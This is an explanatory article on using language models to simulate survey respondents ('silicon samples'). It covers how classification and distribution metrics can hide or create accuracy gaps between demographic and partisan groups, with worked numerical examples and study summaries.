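# Unequal accuracy in language-model predictions of opinions across race, gender, age, education and party

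## How language models are used to predict what people think

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text which words tend to follow others. Since about 2022, social scientists, pollsters and market researchers have used these models to predict how people would answer survey questions. The researcher describes a person or group to the model, adds the question, and treats the output as a forecast of the answer. A set of survey respondents simulated this way is called a silicon sample. The forecasts are more accurate for some groups than for others, and this difference in accuracy is called a subgroup gap.

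Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, used prompts such as one that tells the model to play a US resident in an interview about public health in 2022, during the COVID-19 pandemic. A profile describes a 45-year-old man with four years of college and gives his family income, religion and party identification. The question is whether he agrees or disagrees that vaccines are safe, and the model must reply with a single number from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree).

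Huang and Lee based their profiles on 340 respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey of Americans. They gave each profile ten times to each of three models (GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) and took the model's most frequent reply as its prediction. They then compared each prediction with the number the respondent had chosen. If the prediction is 2 and the respondent chose 4, the prediction is off by two scale points. The mean absolute error is the average of these distances over many people.

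Survey answers are an imperfect check on a model's predictions. A survey records one reply on one day, and someone who ticks "neither agree nor disagree" may hold a middling view or no view. The General Social Survey is also public, so a model may have been trained on its results. Huang and Lee prompted three models to report the published results from memory, without any profile, and in every run, each model's response stated that it did not recall them. This test does not show whether the training text included individual respondents' answers.

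### The surveys

Five surveys recur in this research as the source of real answers:

- The American National Election Studies (ANES) have interviewed American voters around presidential elections since 1948.
- The General Social Survey (GSS), which the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago runs, has tracked Americans' beliefs and attitudes since 1972.
- The Cooperative Election Study (CES) is a very large online survey of American adults, with tens of thousands of respondents in election years.
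- The American Trends Panel (ATP) is a standing group of US adults who answer web surveys for the Pew Research Center, a polling and research organisation. Pew has recruited new members about once a year since 2014, in some years with extra effort to reach underrepresented groups, according to Pew Research Center (2026).
- The World Values Survey (WVS) has asked people in dozens of countries about their values, in waves, since 1981.

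Peng and Yang (2025) explain in *Recalibrating the Compass*, a review of the field, that early studies relied on the two election surveys because they offered ready benchmarks. Later studies moved on to climate change, public health, media habits and social values. The early results therefore come from an easier prediction task, since presidential votes follow party loyalty far more closely than most opinions do.

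### Three ways to set up the prediction

The vaccine prompt is an example of demographic prompting, in which the researcher gives the model a person's traits, such as age, race and party, and asks how that person would answer. This method is cheap and works even for questions that have never appeared in a survey.

Researchers can also give the model the person's answers to other questions. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) presented these answers as a mock interview. In one example, the respondent is a 29-year-old white man with a high-school education, a strong Republican who voted for Donald Trump and feels extremely good when he sees the flag. The interviewer's last question is whether he ever attends religious services, and the model supplies the reply. Argyle and colleagues used eleven answers from each ANES respondent to predict the twelfth. This method overlaps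 with demographic prompting, because most demographic profiles include party identification, which is itself an answer about politics.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) defines a "digital twin" as a language model plus rich information on a particular individual. The paper cites a project that built twins of more than 1,000 people from interview transcripts and reached a relative accuracy of 85 percent on the General Social Survey. This figure is the twins' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers when asked again, so it is higher than the raw share of answers the twins got right. Gupta (2026) reported in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that the twins in a more recent study did not yet reproduce the views of the people they were based on.

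The third set-up trains the model on survey data. The researcher hides some of the real answers, adjusts the model (or a smaller network on top of it) until it reproduces the rest, and then tests it on the hidden answers. Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, did this with five decades of the General Social Survey. The training data can also be a small sample. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, trained models on a pilot sample from a survey about COVID-19 misinformation and found this a balanced approach compared with prompting, although the quality of the results varied across subsamples.

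A gap in accuracy between groups in one of these set-ups may not appear in another, because each set-up gives the model different information about the same person.

### One person's answer and a group's answers

A language model can predict one person's answer or the distribution of answers in a group, which is the share of people who pick each option. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. For example, in a group of ten people, seven might agree with a statement and three disagree. A model that predicts "agree" for all ten is right about seven people but wrongly describes the group as unanimous. A model that predicts three disagreements, but assigns them to three people who agree, gets the distribution exactly right but is right about only four people.

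Some studies predict the distribution of answers within a subgroup, so their predictions can't be checked against an individual's answers. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) described a subgroup to the model as a single persona, sampled 500 replies to each of 193 survey questions, and turned the replies into a distribution for that subgroup.

Huang and Lee measured both targets. On vaccine safety, the predicted distributions were wrong in opposite directions. Among the real respondents, 70 percent agreed or strongly agreed that vaccines are safe, 26 percent were neutral and 4 percent disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone would agree, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34 percent would disagree.

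Researchers also asked about confidence in the federal government's oversight of vaccine safety, and found that a change of prompt improved the score for predicting individuals' answers but worsened the score for predicting the overall distribution. They scored individual predictions with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and which penalises distant misses more than near ones. They scored distributions with the Wasserstein distance, the average number of scale points answers would have to move to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. Rewriting the prompt in the style of a formal survey record raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's kappa by 0.046 on average, but moved its predicted distribution 0.036 points further from the real one. The gain in kappa came from a change in the spread and average of the predictions, not from smaller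 errors.

So "less accurate for this group" can mean two things. A model may reproduce a group's averages and still misjudge many of its members.

### Default opinions and predictions about a group

The opinions a model expresses by default are easy to confuse with its predictions of other people's opinions. A researcher who gives the model a survey question without a profile gets its default opinions, which *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) examined. With a profile, the reply is a prediction about someone else. A model could lean liberal by default and still predict conservatives' answers well, just as a liberal pollster can.

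Argyle and colleagues expressed the relation between the two in a formula. Let V be a vote and B a person's background. In simplified form,

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B),

where the sum runs over all backgrounds. Each term is the chance of the vote given a background, multiplied by how common that background is. A model without a profile draws on its own implicit mix of backgrounds, P(B), which reflects the people who write on the internet and not the electorate. Silicon sampling replaces this mix with the backgrounds of real respondents from a representative survey.

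The replacement corrects P(B), the mix of people in the sample, but not P(V | B), the model's predictions of how those people vote. If the model is wrong about how older Hispanic women vote, including the right number of them in the sample doesn't correct the error. Gaps in accuracy between subgroups arise in P(V | B), and Argyle and colleagues' method depends on the model getting this term right.

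### Algorithmic fidelity

*Out of One, Many* gave the practice much of its vocabulary. Argyle and colleagues at Brigham Young University studied GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. They argued that the model contained many biases, matching those of many different sorts of people, whereas most discussion at the time treated bias as a uniform property of a model. They also argued that a suitable backstory could elicit the biases of a particular sort of person. They used the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how accurately the patterns of ideas and attitudes in a model match those in a range of human sub-populations.

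They proposed four criteria for it:

- People cannot tell the model's text from human text.
- A reader can infer the traits in the backstory from the text that the model produces.
- The text follows naturally from the backstory in form, tone and content.
- The relationships between ideas, traits and behaviour match those in human data.

They set no numerical thresholds, and asked instead for repeated support across measures, data sources and groups.

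In one test, 2,873 hired judges read short lists of words describing Democrats or Republicans, some written by humans and some by GPT-3. The judges thought humans had written 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's lists. In a second test, GPT-3 predicted how respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES) had voted for president, based on descriptions containing up to ten items about each person. Its predictions matched the reported votes in 85 percent of cases for 2012, 87 percent for 2016 and 89 percent for 2020. The 2020 election took place after GPT-3's training text ended.

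The same results showed gaps between subgroups. For 2020, GPT-3 matched 97 percent of strong partisans' votes but only 53 percent of pure independents' votes, little better than chance. Argyle and colleagues noted that political scientists would expect independents to be hard to predict, since they are the most conflicted about the two parties and the least interested in politics.

Whether GPT-3 predicted votes more accurately for Black or white respondents depended on the measure. For the 2012 election, it matched 97 percent of Black respondents' votes and 82 percent of white respondents'. But Cohen's kappa, which discounts matches expected by chance, was 0.31 for Black respondents and 0.64 for white respondents. Black voters chose Barack Obama almost unanimously that year, so a model could match nearly all of their votes by naming Obama every time. Argyle and colleagues, however, considered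 kappa unreliable when answers hardly vary, so they also reported the plain share of matches.

Their claim was about groups, and they wrote that it did not imply a model can simulate a specific individual. Later, Bisbee (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, had ChatGPT adopt personas and rate 11 social and political groups. The average ratings came close to those in the ANES, but even at the group level, the simulated answers varied less than the real ones.

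### Current uses

Silicon samples have since spread well beyond political science departments. The polling company YouGov (2026) promotes its own digital twins to businesses. Market researchers like simulated respondents because they are fast, cheap and easy to scale, according to *Consistently Wrong*, from a research centre's blog (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026). Political campaigns are offered focus groups of hundreds or thousands of synthetic voters, with whatever mix of ages, ethnicities and religions they want to study. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) asked two experts whether these groups give campaigns a clear picture of real voters or an illusion.

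The 2026 US midterm elections provided a test. *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) examines whether silicon samples can mimic respondents in pre-election polls. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 Senate races and reports an error of 8.3 points on the margin between the two parties for synthetic polls, compared with 6.4 points for same-day polling averages. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a stake in the result.

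A more cautious approach combines predictions with human survey answers. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) predict the answers of everyone in a census-scale file and average them. They then correct that average using the predictor's mean error on people who answered the survey, which removes any bias in the predictor from the estimate. With conventional statistical predictors, estimated averages were as precise as if the survey had about 7 to 12 percent more respondents. The gain was smaller with language models.

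Unequal errors carry over into the results unless researchers correct for them. In Pew's own test, synthetic surveys were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). Researchers disagree about what causes such gaps. Some attribute them to the models, others to survey data in which certain groups are harder to predict by any method, and others think the errors fall on groups arbitrarily, changing direction from one question to the next. Researchers also disagree about whether unequal accuracy harms anyone, and whom.

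## What accuracy and F1 scores show and hide about a group

Suppose a model predicts whether each of 1,000 survey respondents favours or opposes a policy, and a researcher checks the predictions against the real answers. Of the respondents, 660 favour the policy and 340 oppose it. The model predicts 607 of the supporters and 204 of the opponents correctly. These numbers are invented, but every study of subgroup gaps has to reduce counts like these to a few scores, and the choice of score can determine whether a gap appears.

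### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right:

accuracy = correct predictions / all predictions

Here it is 811 out of 1,000, or 0.81. Accuracy treats all mistakes alike. Precision and recall take one response option at a time. For "favour", the true positives (TP) are the supporters whom the model predicted to be supporters, the false positives (FP) are opponents whom it predicted to be supporters, and the false negatives (FN) are supporters whom it predicted to be opponents. Then

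precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

The model found 607 of the 660 supporters, so its recall on "favour" is 0.92. It also predicted that 136 opponents would favour the policy, so 607 of its 743 "favour" predictions were correct, a precision of 0.82.

A model can buy recall at the expense of precision by predicting "favour" for everyone. The F1 score combines the two in a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower one:

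F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

With a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.55, but F1 is 0.18. The per-class F1 is the F1 score for one response option. In the example, it is 0.87 for "favour" and 0.68 for "oppose".

The F1 score for "favour" does not count the opponents whom the model identified correctly, so an F1 score means little unless the study names the option it was calculated for. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, constructed a set of 1,000 predictions with an accuracy of 0.97. F1 was 0.73 for the option that 50 people chose and 0.98 for the option that the other 950 chose.

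Researchers often want one number for the whole question. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the per-class scores over all K options, and weighted F1 counts each option in proportion to the number of people who chose it:

macro-F1 = (F1₁ + F1₂ + … + F1_K) / K

weighted F1 = Σ (n_k / N) × F1_k

where n_k is the number of people who chose option k and N is the total. In the example, macro-F1 is 0.77 and weighted F1 is 0.80. The two can lie much further apart. In a three-option case from Baygin and colleagues, only 50 of 1,000 people chose the third option, and its F1 was 0.44. Macro-F1 was 0.71, while weighted F1 was 0.89, the same as accuracy to two decimals. Weighted F1 thus adds little to accuracy, and *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) found no clear reason to prefer it. Some papers also report micro-F1, which pools the counts over all options before computing the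 score. When each person gives exactly one answer, micro-F1 is simply accuracy under another name, as Hu and Zhou (2024), in *Unveiling LLM Evaluation Focused on Metrics*, explain.

### Rare answers are not minority groups

Macro-F1 gives equal weight to each answer option, however few people choose it. This has given it a reputation for protecting minorities, but it does not give equal weight to each group of people, and members of a minority group may choose common answers as well as rare ones.

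Per-class F1 scores reveal failures on particular answers that an overall score can hide. In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?*, von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had language models sort the reasons about 5,000 Germans gave for taking part in a survey into 22 categories. F1 was around 0.9 for reasons such as payment or interest, but between 0.02 and 0.3 for "no reason", "other" and "other survey characteristics". Two of those weak categories were among the five most common, so rarity doesn't fully explain the low scores.

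Accuracy and F1 scores calculated over everyone together don't show how well a model predicts the opinions of each group. The 1,000 respondents in the example come from two groups. Group A has 900 members, of whom 630 favour the policy and 270 oppose it. The model correctly predicts 580 of the supporters and 190 of the opponents. Group B has 100 members, of whom 30 favour the policy and 70 oppose it. The model correctly predicts 27 of these supporters and 14 of these opponents.

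| | Group A (900) | Group B (100) | Everyone (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really favour | 630 | 30 | 660 |
| Predicted to favour | 660 | 83 | 743 |
| Accuracy | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| Precision, "favour" | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| Recall, "favour" | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| F1, "favour" | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Precision, "oppose" | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Recall, "oppose" | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| F1, "oppose" | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
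| Macro-F1 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.77 |

The model's predictions for group B are less accurate than a coin flip. It predicts that the group favours the policy by 83 to 17, when the group actually opposes it by 70 to 30. The right-hand column does not show this. Pooled accuracy is the average of the groups' accuracies weighted by their size, so a 45-point gap for a tenth of the sample lowers the total by only 4.5 points.

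Macro-F1 doesn't fix this problem, because it gives equal weight to the two answers but not to the two groups. Of the 340 opponents, 270 belong to group A, so the score mostly reflects the model's moderately good performance on them. "Oppose" is the less common answer in the whole sample but the majority view in group B. A researcher who sees the pooled F1 of 0.68 might conclude that the model is somewhat weak on a less popular opinion, without realising that it misclassifies most of group B's opponents.

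### When base rates create the gap

Computing F1 separately for each group solves that problem, but F1 also depends on the base rate, which is the share of a group that actually gives the answer. Two groups with different base rates can get very different F1 scores even if the model correctly identifies the same share of supporters in both groups and the same share of opponents.

A hypothetical model has a recall of 0.9 on "favour" and 0.7 on "oppose" in each of two groups of 100 people. In the first group, 50 people favour the policy. The model correctly labels 45 of them but also labels 15 of the 50 opponents as in favour, so its precision on "favour" is 45/60, or 0.75, and its F1 is 0.82. In the second group, only 10 people favour the policy. The model correctly labels 9 of them, but with 90 opponents instead of 50, it mislabels 27. Precision drops to 9/36, or 0.25, and F1 to 0.39.

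The general formula makes the dependence visible. If b is the base rate of "favour", r the recall on "favour" and s the recall on "oppose", then

F1 = 2br / (b + br + (1 − b)(1 − s))

The last term in the denominator is the share of the group who are opponents the model mistakes for supporters, and it grows as b shrinks. When Baygin and colleagues held the two recalls at 0.8 and 0.9 and lowered the base rate from one half to one in a thousand, F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.02. In practice the two recalls rarely stay constant. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) argues that recall on an answer also tends to fall as the answer becomes rarer, which lowers F1 further.

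Macro-F1 has the same problem. It is 0.80 in the first group of 100 and 0.60 in the second. Accuracy also falls, from 0.80 to 0.72, because the second group contains more opponents, whom the model identifies less reliably. Balanced accuracy, the average of the recalls, is 0.80 in both. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends it for this reason when researchers compare data sets with different mixes of answers. However, it is less stable in small groups. Half of the second group's score depends on ten people, and one more miss among them would lower it by five points.

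The gap in F1 is still real. If a campaign wrote to the 36 predicted supporters in the second group, 27 of the letters would go to opponents, while a much larger share of its letters to the first group would reach supporters. But the gap does not establish that the model has learned less about how people in the second group think.

### Always guessing the commonest answer

Accuracy has a related weakness, which favours one-sided groups. Suppose a model knows nothing about a person except the group's overall opinions. If a share p₁ of the group gives the commonest answer, p₂ the next and so on, and the model gives those answers with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, then the chance of a match is

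p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … ≤ p₁(q₁ + q₂ + …) = p₁

Li, Li and Qiu (2025) prove in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* that always giving the most common answer maximises the expected number of matches. That strategy is right 95 percent of the time in a group where 95 percent agree, but 55 percent of the time in a group that splits 55 to 45. The 40-point gap comes entirely from how much each group's members agree with one another. GPT-3's near-perfect score on Black voters in 2012 is an example of this effect.

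A rule that always predicts the most common answer can have higher accuracy than a useful model. Baygin and colleagues compared a rule that always answers "no" with a model that finds 80 of the 100 real "yes" cases among 10,000 people. The rule's accuracy is 0.99 and the model's is 0.95. The model ranks higher on per-class F1 because the rule scores zero on "yes".

An accuracy score therefore needs a baseline for comparison. Always guessing "favour" in group A and "oppose" in group B would have been right for 70 percent of people in each group. The model was right for 86 percent of group A and 41 percent of group B, which is 16 points above the baseline in group A and 29 points below it in group B.

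Real models often look modest by this standard. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested four models on ten questions from the General Social Survey. The most capable was Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also built a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. The best model and the lookup table both reached an accuracy of 0.59. Logistic regression, a conventional statistical method, reached 0.62 using the same facts about each person. On 16 questions from the World Values Survey, the lookup table scored 0.39, while the models scored between 0.17 and 0.25 when they had to give a single answer. Without these comparisons, it would be hard to tell whether 0.59 was a good score, and a score of 0.25 might have been blamed on hard questions.

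### Rankings, distances and distributions

Accuracy and F1 require a definite prediction for each person, whereas AUC (area under the curve) uses scores. AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen "yes" respondent a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" respondent, with ties counting as half, so random guessing gives 0.5. It doesn't depend on the share of respondents who say "yes", as long as the distribution of scores within each of the two answer groups stays the same. A model that returns only "favour" or "oppose" doesn't supply a graded score, so the researcher must ask for a probability or get one from the probabilities the model assigns to words.

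AUC does not measure whether the predicted probabilities are right. In another case from Baygin and colleagues, three versions of a model shared an AUC of 0.83, although one was far too confident and another far too cautious. An AUC computed over everyone can also hide a model's failure to distinguish between people in the same group. For example, a model might give all Democrats the same high score and all Republicans the same low one. If there are equal numbers of each, and 80 percent of Democrats and 20 percent of Republicans answer "yes", the AUC over everyone is 0.80. Within each party it is 0.5, because everyone in the party has the same score.

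When answers lie on a scale, mean absolute error penalizes a distant miss more than a near one. It can still rank models differently from other scores. On vaccine safety, Huang and Lee found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest weighted kappa of their three models (0.32) but also the largest mean absolute error (0.97 points on a five-point scale). Its predictions were more spread out than the real answers, which can raise kappa on its own.

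An average error can also hide a few very large ones. Baygin and colleagues constructed one model that is off by 2 points in each of 100 cases and another that is off by 0.5 in 95 cases and by 30 in the other five. Their mean absolute errors are almost identical, at 2.00 and 1.98. If those five cases were the only members of a small group in the sample, the second model's average error would not show how poorly it predicted that group.

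Distribution distances drop the individual altogether and compare a group's predicted answers with its real ones as a whole. One of them is the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, use a version that runs from 0 to 1. For a question with K ordered options,

distance = (|P₁ − Q₁| + … + |P_{K−1} − Q_{K−1}|) / (K − 1)

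where P_k is the share of real people who chose option k or a lower one, and Q_k is the predicted share. With two options this is just the error in the percentage. It comes to 0.03 for group A and 0.53 for group B, so the measure catches the failure that the pooled scores missed. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a common alternative, ignores the order of the options. To that measure, mistaking "strongly agree" for "agree" is as bad as mistaking it for "strongly disagree".

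A good distribution score does not imply good individual predictions. When Chen and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 for a probability for each option instead of a single answer, its Jensen–Shannon divergence on the General Social Survey fell from 0.090 to 0.011, but its individual accuracy barely changed, from 0.587 to 0.583.

A high score does not imply that the model has captured how groups differ. Da Silva and colleagues divided respondents in five countries into more than 600 small demographic groups and scored the predicted distribution of answers for each, across 164 combinations of model version, question and method of getting an answer. The median score was 0.83 out of 1. But a baseline that ignores demographics and predicts the same average distribution for every group matched or beat the model in 157 of the 164 cases. A model can score well on every group simply because most groups'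 answers are close to the average. The researchers also checked whether groups that resemble each other in the survey resemble each other in the predictions. They used a correlation in which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, and the median was 0.06.

### Matching the answers but missing the respondents

All of these scores assess one question at a time, so a silicon sample can score well on every one of them without containing anyone who resembles a real respondent. Suppose half of a population supports both gun control and higher immigration, and the other half supports neither. A silicon sample in which half the people support only gun control and the rest support only higher immigration would get both percentages right, but no simulated person would have the same combination of views as any real person.

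Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) measured this failure in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*. They took 100 questions from the US part of the World Values Survey (2,594 respondents) and 100 from the 2024 American National Election Studies (5,453 respondents). They defined groups, such as women in their thirties, by up to eight traits, and had each of six models generate 100 respondents for each group. The models answered the questions one by one, with up to three of the simulated respondent's earlier answers in the prompt.

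Each respondent, real or simulated, then becomes a point whose position depends on all 100 answers. Kumagae and Kaneko measured the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one and took the 95th percentile, which describes the people the sample covers worst. They divided this by the same figure for real people and their nearest real neighbours, and called the result the respondent coverage gap. A value of 1 means that the silicon sample covers the population as well as a second human sample would. As a check, they replaced the simulated people with real ones and got 1.00 on both surveys.

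| | World Values Survey (US) | Election Studies 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A second human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copula (keeps correlations between pairs of questions) | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn independently from the real shares | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |

All six models did worse than a method that draws each answer at random from the real percentages, ignoring how a person's answers relate to each other. Correcting the models' answers to match the real percentages on every question lowered the gap to 1.13–1.15 on the first survey and 1.18–1.23 on the second. That was better than the random draws but still worse than the copula, a statistical method that also reproduces how answers to pairs of questions are related. After the correction, the question-by-question distances for all the methods were between 0.08 and 0.11, too close to tell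 the methods apart.

The comparison somewhat favors the statistical methods, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people they tested them on. The human benchmark has no such advantage, and none of the language models reached it. Including all of a simulated person's earlier answers in the prompt narrowed the gap for every model, and using larger models such as GPT-5.4 usually narrowed it too, but no setting beat the copula. Simulating more people did not close the gap either. With 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 real ones, the three models tested at this size still scored between 1.09 and 1.13 on the World Values Survey.

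Llama-3.3-70B's simulated people clustered around typical respondents, so unusual respondents had no simulated counterpart. On the election survey, GPT-5.4-nano and two other models instead produced people unlike anyone in the real sample. Clustering is the more important failure for subgroup gaps, because a model can reproduce a group's percentages on every question while omitting its atypical members, which makes the group look more uniform than it is.

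### Equal accuracy as a standard

If researchers want to say that a model treats groups equally, they need a rule for what equal means. The simplest is overall accuracy equality, which requires the same accuracy in every group:

P(prediction = answer | group A) = P(prediction = answer | group B)

*Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys* (2025) applies this criterion to survey prediction and credits it to the criminologist Richard Berk and colleagues. The criterion extends easily to questions with many options. According to *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), it suits cases in which both kinds of error are equally bad.

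A model can be equally accurate for two groups and still predict a difference of opinion that doesn't exist. Suppose two groups of 100 people are each split evenly on a policy, and the model correctly predicts the opinions of 80 people in each. In the first group, all 20 errors are supporters predicted to be opponents, so predicted support is 30 percent. In the second, all 20 are opponents predicted to be supporters, so predicted support is 70 percent. The predictions show a 40-point gap between groups whose actual support is the same.

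A stricter rule, equalized odds, requires the recall on each answer to be the same in every group. It guarantees equal overall accuracy only if the groups have the same base rate or the model recognises both answers equally well. In the base-rate example above, the recalls are 0.9 and 0.7 in both groups, yet accuracy is 0.80 in one and 0.72 in the other. This contradicts *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), which states that a model that satisfies equalized odds always satisfies overall accuracy equality too. In general, a model cannot equalise several error measures at once when base rates differ, so a study that reports "no gap" has to name the measure.

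### What a study should report

A study of subgroup gaps should publish a table like the one for groups A and B, with precision, recall and F1 for every response option in every group, along with the number of people who gave each answer. It should also report the accuracy of always guessing each group's most common answer. Better still, it should publish the raw counts for each pair of predicted and actual answers, so readers can compute any score.

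Each score also needs a confidence interval, and the Wilson interval is a standard choice for proportions such as accuracy and recall. Group B's accuracy of 0.41 has a 95 percent interval from 0.32 to 0.51. Its recall of 0.20 on "oppose", based on 70 people, has an interval from 0.12 to 0.31. Both scores are clearly bad, but many real subgroups are too small to support such a firm conclusion. The least educated group in Huang and Lee's sample had 21 members, and if a model were right about 14 of them, its accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.83.

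These intervals are valid only if every prediction is an independent test, which isn't the case when the same people answer many questions. Resampling people, each with all their answers, instead of single answers corrects for this. In an example with 700 predictions about ten people, Baygin and colleagues found that this widened the interval for an accuracy of 0.86 from 0.83–0.88 to 0.68–0.92. Resampling also works for F1, whose interval has no simple formula.

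Small groups are a particular problem for macro-F1. If nobody in a group chose an option and the model never predicted it, that option's F1 is zero divided by zero. Software may leave the option out of the average or count its F1 as zero. In one of Baygin and colleagues' examples, counting it as zero instead of leaving it out lowered macro-F1 from 0.67 to 0.44. If people chose an option that the model never predicted, as happened with the neutral answer on vaccine safety, precision is undefined, but recall and F1 are zero.

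Studies should also state how they count refusals and unreadable replies. Llama-3.1-8B gave invalid output 85 percent of the time when Chen and colleagues asked it for probabilities on the World Values Survey. von der Heyde and colleagues counted missing classifications as failures in their per-category scores, since dropping them would have inflated F1 for the categories that the models most often left blank. Dropping refusals would likewise inflate a group's F1 score if a model refused to answer for that group more often than for others.

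## How accuracy differs by race, gender, age, education, ideology and party

Language models usually predict Democrats' answers better than Republicans', the left's better than the right's, and college graduates' better than those of people with less schooling. Gaps by age, gender and race are less consistent, and some disappear or reverse when the model, the question or the measure changes.

### Party

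In their vaccine study, Huang and Lee divided their 340 respondents into Democrats, Republicans and independents, counting people who merely lean towards a party as independents. On vaccine safety, every model was less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats:

| Model | Mean absolute error, Democrats | Mean absolute error, Republicans | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.61 | 0.86 | 1.4 |
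| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.58 | 1.23 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 1.62 | 2.7 |

GPT-5.4-mini did worst on independents, with an error of 0.99. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error for Republicans was 1.62, which is very large on a scale that spans only four points. Republicans' and Democrats' real answers differed by just 0.64 points on average.

These gaps came from opposite mistakes. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone would agree that vaccines are safe, with 68 percent agreeing strongly. In reality, 53 percent of Democrats and fewer than a quarter of Republicans agreed strongly, so such predictions are more accurate for Democrats. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted far too much disagreement. Its error for Democrats was small, so it probably attributed most of the excess disagreement to Republicans and independents.

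All three models also rarely or never predicted the neutral answer, which 26 percent of the respondents chose. GPT-5.4-mini predicted it for nobody, Gemini 3 Flash for 1 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 5 percent. GPT-5.4-mini was therefore off by at least one scale point for every neutral respondent, which accounts for at least 0.26 of its average error of 0.82. A group with more neutral members would have larger errors for this reason alone.

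The models avoided the middle of some scales but overused it on a question about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety. They placed between 56 and 86 percent of people in the middle of its three options, "only some confidence", compared with 38 percent in reality. To explain the avoidance, Huang and Lee suggest that many people choose "neither agree nor disagree" because they have no opinion, whereas the models infer a position from every profile. They cite Pew's test of synthetic respondents, in which 16 percent of real people chose "not sure", compared with 4 percent of synthetic ones. The explanation remains a conjecture because nobody asked the neutral respondents what they meant.

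Republicans may also differ from Democrats in age, schooling or religion. To separate these traits, Huang and Lee regressed each model's errors on all six traits in the profile. On vaccine safety, party was the only trait associated with larger errors in all three models. The expected error rose by about 0.3 points for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.7 for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from strong Democrat to strong Republican, the two ends of the seven-point party scale. The six traits together explained 28 percent of the variation in Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors but only 7 percent in GPT-5.4-mini's. On the oversight question, party made a clear difference only for Gemini 3 Flash.

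For comparison, the study also gave the same six facts to an ordered logit, a form of regression for answers on an ordered scale. Its average error was 0.70 on vaccine safety and 0.49 on oversight, smaller than the language models' in five of six comparisons. However, Huang and Lee report the ordered logit's error only for the whole sample, so readers can't tell whether it is also less accurate for Republicans. If it is, part of the gap comes from the survey answers and not from the language models.

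Most other evidence also indicates that AI estimates represent Republican viewpoints less well than Democratic ones. Pew Research Center reports this pattern in a summary of its own and other studies.

In a test by the polling firm Verasight, GPT-5.4 predicted Democrats' opinions less accurately than those of Republicans or independents (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*). Verasight built 1,000 simulated adults from census records and used statistical models to assign each one a party, an ideology and a 2024 vote. GPT-5.4 then estimated the probability of each answer to 16 questions. Compared with the answers of about 15,000 real respondents, the predicted percentages were off by 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The error for the whole population was only 6.6 points because errors in opposite directions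 partly cancelled. Verasight sells human surveys, so its figures are secondary evidence.

GPT-5.4's predictions for both parties were too close to an even split, making Democrats look less left-leaning and Republicans less right-leaning than they were. By contrast, Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reported that Pew's synthetic respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

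Verasight's method may explain part of this contrast. Separate models assigned party, ideology and past vote, so simulated Democrats may have been conservative or have voted for Trump more often than real Democrats. Such mixed profiles would push any predictor towards an even split. Morris and colleagues estimate that the assigned traits were off by about 3.6 percentage points overall.

### Ideology

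Evidence on ideology also comes from outside the American two-party system. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used data from Brazucracia, an online experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers saw pairs of policy proposals from the candidates' programmes and picked the one they preferred. The data contain 8,719 choices by 267 people among 67 proposals.

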